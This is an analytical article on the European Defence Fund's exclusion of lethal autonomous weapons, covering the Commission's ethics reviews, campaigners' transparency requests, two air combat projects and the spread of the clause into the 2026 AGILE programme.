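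Bütikofer called the rest of the deal a scandal. He said that a right-wing majority had given up many positions that the Industry Committee had supported, and that the Fund could now finance nuclear weapons, white phosphorus and depleted uranium ammunition. In Greens/EFA's *European Defence Fund boost for the defence industry with no Parliamentary scrutiny* (2019), after the April vote, he described the exclusion as the "only glimmer of hope". His complaint also covered weapons of mass destruction in general, which goes too far because the first paragraph of the article rules out chemical and biological weapons. The complaint is stronger for nuclear weapons, which the law does not name.

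The complaint about scrutiny concerns who sets the Fund's priorities. For the smaller programme, the Parliament had asked in March 2018 for the right to block the Commission's spending plan within two months. Under the Fund's law, the Commission adopts a plan each year together with a committee of government representatives, and the Parliament has no veto. Members therefore cannot stop the Fund from financing a category of weapons they object to unless the law already excludes it, so the exact wording of Article 10(6) matters more.

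Supporters of the Fund had other concerns. The official reasons, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2018)476* (2021), start with an unstable neighbourhood and the rising cost of equipment. Governments are almost the only customers for arms, so companies cannot pay for large research projects themselves and hope to recover the money from other buyers. In her report on the earlier programme, Grossetête similarly argued that European countries were duplicating each other's weapons while Russia and China spent more, and that reliance on foreign technology limited the EU's freedom to act.

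None of this requires autonomous weapons that target people, so a member could support both the Fund and the exclusion, as many presumably did. Bütikofer disputed the case for the Fund, saying that it left military duplication and overcapacity untouched. The law does discourage duplication to some extent. Most projects need at least three participants from three countries, and before the Fund pays for a prototype, at least two governments must intend to buy the product or use the technology together. But the law cannot make governments give up the rival weapons they already pay for at home.

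## Has the funding exclusion worked, and has it spread to later EU laws?

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the exclusion has ever stopped a project. The Commission checks every proposal before it signs a funding agreement, but it discloses very little about what the checks find. Lawmakers did not change the exclusion's wording when they amended the Fund's law in 2024 and 2025, and in October 2026 they put almost the same sentence into a second defence programme.

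### How the Commission checks a project

The funding exclusion makes a proposal for an excluded weapon ineligible. Such a proposal could also fail the ethics check that Article 7 of the Fund's law requires for every proposal. The Commission must reject any proposal it considers ethically unacceptable.

The ethics check has up to three steps. The companies and institutes applying together first assess their own project. The Commission and independent experts then use that self-assessment to screen the proposal for serious ethical issues. If they find any, they can examine the proposal more fully in an ethics assessment. The Commission writes any conditions into the funding agreement. Under the EU regulation, the experts should include people with recognised expertise in defence ethics and come from as many member states as possible.

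Turek describes what applicants have to answer. The form begins with broad areas, such as human embryonic stem cells, personal data and AI. For a project that involves AI, applicants follow guidance that the Commission issued in July 2021, which asks them:

- which functions of the weapon will be automated or autonomous;
- whether the AI could make the weapon indiscriminate;
- if the AI is meant to influence or support human decisions, how people will "maintain meaningful control over the most important aspects" of the process;
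- how the people affected will know that AI is involved.

These questions cover more than the exclusion does, because they apply to weapons that target radars as well as those that target people. If an answer raises concerns, the Commission can still approve the project with conditions, but it cannot fund an excluded weapon at all.

The guidance is also vague about how much human control is enough. Pere Brunet's *The European Defence Fund: The Opaque Use of Public Funds* (2024) quotes a passage in which it names three forms of oversight, "human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop, human-in-command". Usually, a person in the loop approves each decision, a person on the loop watches and can step in, and a person in command decides when and how to use the system. The third could describe an officer who launches a weapon that then chooses its own targets.

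Another weakness is that the check takes place before the Commission signs the agreement, when the design may still be vague. Companies must report later changes that could affect their eligibility, but this duty is in the article that sets out which companies qualify, so a company could argue that it does not cover changes to the weapon itself. The EU does not own the products of the projects it funds, and the exclusion does not prevent a company from later removing a control that the experts had relied on.

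### What campaigners found out

Brunet wrote the study for the Centre Delàs, a peace research centre in Barcelona, drawing mainly on work for the European Network Against Arms Trade (ENAAT). The study covers the Fund's first call for proposals, in 2021. The Commission received 142 proposals and chose 60, awarding them €1.17 billion in total. Brunet examined six of the larger projects, worth €396.7 million, or 34% of the total, although the study's summary gives the share as nearly half.

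In May 2024 ENAAT first requested all documents on how the Commission had reviewed the legal and ethical compliance of 101 projects from the 2021 and 2022 calls. The Commission interpreted this as a request for four general documents. One was already public, and the Commission refused to release the other three, saying that disclosure would seriously undermine its decision-making. ENAAT appealed, arguing that the public had an overriding interest in weapons that could change how wars are fought. On 1 August the Commission's Secretariat-General agreed and ordered the release of two notes on international humanitarian law and a description of the Fund's methodology.

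Brunet found little in the four documents beyond lists of treaties and references. The appeal did establish that the Commission could not keep its general procedures secret. But none of the documents was an assessment of a particular project, so ENAAT still could not see how the experts had applied those procedures.

Members of the Parliament's Left group also put written questions to the Commission. In June 2023 Özlem Demirel asked whether it had ever modified, suspended or rejected a project on ethical grounds, and how often. The Commission replied almost ten months later that it had not rejected any proposal with a conditional ethics clearance, because the applicants had carried out the recommendations or requirements while preparing the funding agreement.

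This statement covers only proposals that the experts had cleared subject to conditions. It leaves out any that they refused to clear, and any that the Commission may have rejected as ineligible under Article 10(6) without reaching an ethical judgement. The reply suggests that the check led to changes in some projects, but the Commission did not say how many or what they were.

Demirel also asked who the experts were and what steps the Commission took to ensure that new weapons were lawful. The Commission withheld the names, as the Fund's law requires. It said that projects complied with international law, including the rule that states must review the legality of new weapons, but did not describe any steps.

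Brunet reports that the Commission excluded no companies from the 2021 call, and doubts that it seriously applied the rules in the EU's general Financial Regulation on which companies may receive public money. Brunet's concern is corruption in the arms industry, and the finding does not show whether the Commission turned down any autonomous weapons.

Brunet's main complaint is that the procedure relies too much on what applicants say about themselves. The study calls the self-assessments "basically a box-ticking exercise". ENAAT asked how outside experts could reach a different view of a project if they had only the applicant's description. According to Brunet, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, and several members of the Parliament had also repeatedly raised concerns about the secrecy of the ethical checks, both for the Fund and for the two programmes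 before it.

The criticism of secrecy is well supported, but the claim about box-ticking goes further than the evidence. At least one of the six projects received ethical conditions after a full assessment, so the experts do more than process paperwork. Brunet also opposes the Fund as a whole and wants Europe to redirect its military spending to other purposes. The six projects were selected to cover different technologies and large budgets, not the weapons most likely to break the rule, and one of them develops medicines against toxins and radiation.

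### Why an absence of rejections proves little

Suppose the Commission had never rejected a proposal because of the exclusion. There are several possible reasons, and they point in different directions.

Companies may know the rule and not propose weapons that would break it, and applicants may have added human controls in response to the experts' questions. In both cases the exclusion would be working even though no proposal was rejected. Companies can also bid only on topics that the Commission has listed after a vote by government representatives, so an excluded weapon would have to fit a topic that officials had already approved.

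The experts may also have missed something because an applicant described a weapon too favourably. Or the exclusion may be so narrow that it covers hardly any realistic project, in which case the Commission would have no reason to reject one even if its checks were perfect.

These explanations would be easier to separate if the Commission published how many proposals raised questions about autonomy, how many it found ineligible under Article 10(6), and what changes it required. Of the 142 proposals in 2021, 82 received no funding, and some of them could have failed because of Article 10(6). The Commission has good grounds to keep the technical details of weapons secret, but such totals would reveal very little to an enemy. The law also says that the ethics procedures should be "as transparent as possible".

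Brunet would go further and require each project to state whether, when and how its system can react autonomously to unexpected situations. The study also recommends that independent civilian ethics committees examine all AI in the Fund's projects. Disclosure seems more useful, because a new committee that saw only the applicants' own descriptions would have the same problem as the current experts.

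### Two air combat projects

Two of Brunet's six projects deal with fighter aircraft that operate with drones. The Commission's written answers of April 2024, which the study reproduces, give some idea of how far the exclusion can be applied to these projects.

EPIIC received €75 million to develop cockpit systems for future fighters. Demirel and Marc Botenga, also of the Left group, asked which tasks the aircraft would perform automatically and which would stay under the pilot's direct control. The Commission did not list the tasks. It said pilots would "always supervise" all the crewed and uncrewed aircraft under their responsibility. It also said the funding agreement contained ethical recommendations and conditions, but did not describe them.

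On this evidence, EPIIC probably falls outside the exclusion, because it develops a cockpit, and a pilot who supervises a drone may at least be able to control it. A firm answer would depend on whether the project also develops any part of the drone's attack functions, whether the drone could attack people, and who selects the target. It would also help to know how many drones a pilot supervises, how long the pilot has to refuse an attack, and what the drone does if it loses contact.

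Whether supervision is meaningful depends on how much time the pilot has and how many drones the pilot supervises. Brunet cites research on automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a computer's suggestion without looking for contrary evidence. A pilot who has a few seconds to judge each suggestion from several drones while flying a fighter may approve nearly all of them. The law does not specify whether that would still count as meaningful human control.

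The other project, EICACS, received €74.8 million for common standards that would let different countries' crewed and uncrewed aircraft fight together. It also develops guidance on how to build, validate and approve AI functions, including safety-critical ones. Botenga asked for at least five technical requirements for the AI on board. The Commission named none but referred to a general checklist for trustworthy AI and to the ethics review that every proposal undergoes.

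The exclusion almost certainly does not apply to EICACS, because a standard for communications or testing is not a weapon. That holds even if a manufacturer later uses the standard in a drone that selects and attacks people by itself. Valero's 2017 amendment, with its ban on contributing components and software, might have covered such work, but the exclusion that became law leaves such work to the ethics check.

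The Commission's answers on the other four projects give even less reason to suspect that they involve an excluded weapon. It said, for example, that an armoured vehicle project would not design or build new uncrewed vehicles, and that no AI was planned for a surveillance project. Nothing in the answers shows that the Fund paid for a weapon it should have refused. However, the answers cover six of 60 projects, and the Commission chose how to describe them.

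### Changes to the Fund's law

Lawmakers have amended the Fund's law twice, in February 2024 and December 2025, but neither amendment changed the funding exclusion or the ethics article. The 2025 amendment opened the Fund to Ukraine, so the exclusion now also applies to projects with Ukrainian companies.

A third set of changes is part of the Defence Readiness Omnibus, a package of laws meant to remove administrative obstacles for the arms industry. Governments' ambassadors confirmed the text on 17 June 2026. The Council of the European Union's *defence readiness and facilitating defence investments and conditions for defence industry* (2026) shows that it too leaves both provisions as they are. Three of its changes could nevertheless affect how well the checks work:

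- The Commission may let outside bodies run the selection of projects, which the law had so far forbidden. They must follow the same rules, and the ethics article still makes the Commission responsible for screening.
- Small companies get shorter and simpler application and evaluation procedures.
- The Fund may pay for tests in Ukraine "under realistic operational conditions", with effect from January 2025.

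The first two could leave less time for questions about human control, or put people with less experience of the exclusion in charge of choosing projects, though neither effect has been shown yet. Tests in Ukraine may show whether an operator can keep control when communications are poor, but they also bring weapons under development closer to a war.

The recitals justify the changes by citing an interim evaluation, which found the Fund effective overall but too bureaucratic. The Fund's law requires that evaluation to cover the ethics procedures, but the recitals do not mention those procedures. They deal with funding rules, award criteria and administrative burdens.

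Campaigners focused on another part of the package. The Good Lobby, a civil society organisation, objected in *The EU Defence Omnibus is now law* (2026) to licences that let companies send unlimited quantities of military goods to approved recipients in other EU countries for several years. It warned that governments would lose track of where components for drones and autonomous systems ended up. More than 20 organisations had joined it in an earlier protest, but it did not list them, so it is unclear whether PAX was one of them. Brunet credits the work on the Fund to four researchers from ENAAT's EU project and does not mention PAX.

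### AGILE

The exclusion has spread most clearly to AGILE, the Programme for Agile and Rapid Defence Innovation, which will give €115 million to small and medium-sized companies in 2027. This is about 1% of the Fund's budget, but AGILE may well receive more proposals for autonomous weapons than its size suggests, because it supports cheap products that armies can use within one to three years. Its recitals also mention "Unmanned Autonomous Systems" among the technologies that have proved relevant in Ukraine, and a company can apply alone, whereas most of the Fund's projects need three participants.

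The Commission proposed AGILE on 26 March 2026, apparently without a clause on autonomous weapons. Governments added one to their negotiating position, set out in the 29 May version of the Council of the European Union's *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation (AGILE)* (2026). Their clause, worded differently from the Fund's, ruled out any project "related to" a lethal autonomous system if no responsible chain of human command governed the system or if nobody could use it in compliance with international humanitarian law.

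This clause was in some ways broader than the Fund's exclusion. Its phrase "related to" could cover software and components. The clause was not limited to strikes against humans, and it made no exception for defensive weapons.

The governments' clause required much less of the people in charge, though. The Fund's exclusion most clearly covers a drone that searches for people and attacks them with nobody able to intervene. If an officer ordered the drone's launch and answered for the result, that would arguably be a responsible chain of command, and under the governments' clause the drone could then have received EU money as long as there was some lawful way to use it. The part about humanitarian law also added little, because another point in the same list already barred products that international law prohibits.

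The final text instead repeats the Fund's exclusion almost word for word, with the same exceptions. The Council of the European Union sent the text to the Parliament on 22 July, after ambassadors endorsed it.

The Parliament probably asked for this. Governments had settled on a different test in May, and two of the Parliament's committees proposed their own amendments on 29 June, according to a European Parliament summary. The sentence may also have been the easiest compromise, since all 27 governments had accepted it in 2021. Either way, governments had a test that avoided the phrase "meaningful human control" and gave it up within two months. This supports Turek's view that the phrase is a workable legal test better than the 2021 vote did, because in 2021 governments had billions of euros for their industries at stake.

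AGILE also bars projects related to cluster munitions, an exclusion that governments had already included in May. The Parliament had asked for the same exclusion in the Fund's predecessor but did not get it.

The European Parliament approved AGILE on 6 October by 536 votes to 101, with 16 abstentions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs approve €115m defence fund to fast-track tech from lab to battlefield* (2026). The Council then formally adopted it, as The News International's *EU clears €115M AGILE initiative to boost small-scale defense tech and startups* (2026) reported on 12 October.

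The copied sentence has the same gaps as the original, so a small company may, for example, use AGILE money for a munition that finds and attacks vehicles by itself.

Enforcement may be harder than under the Fund, because AGILE aims to decide on grants within four months of an application. For some calls, the Commission may choose projects and sign agreements based on the applicants' own declaration that they are eligible. It must complete a final evaluation before paying, and must end the agreement if the company does not qualify. A false declaration should therefore not lead to a payment, as long as the Commission examines the weapon closely in that evaluation. The "control" that the text specifically lists as something applicants may declare for themselves refers to who owns the company. As with the Fund, the names of the outside experts will stay secret.

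Both programmes end on 31 December 2027. Neither exclusion will automatically apply to the defence programmes that follow, so the Parliament and governments will have to agree on one again.
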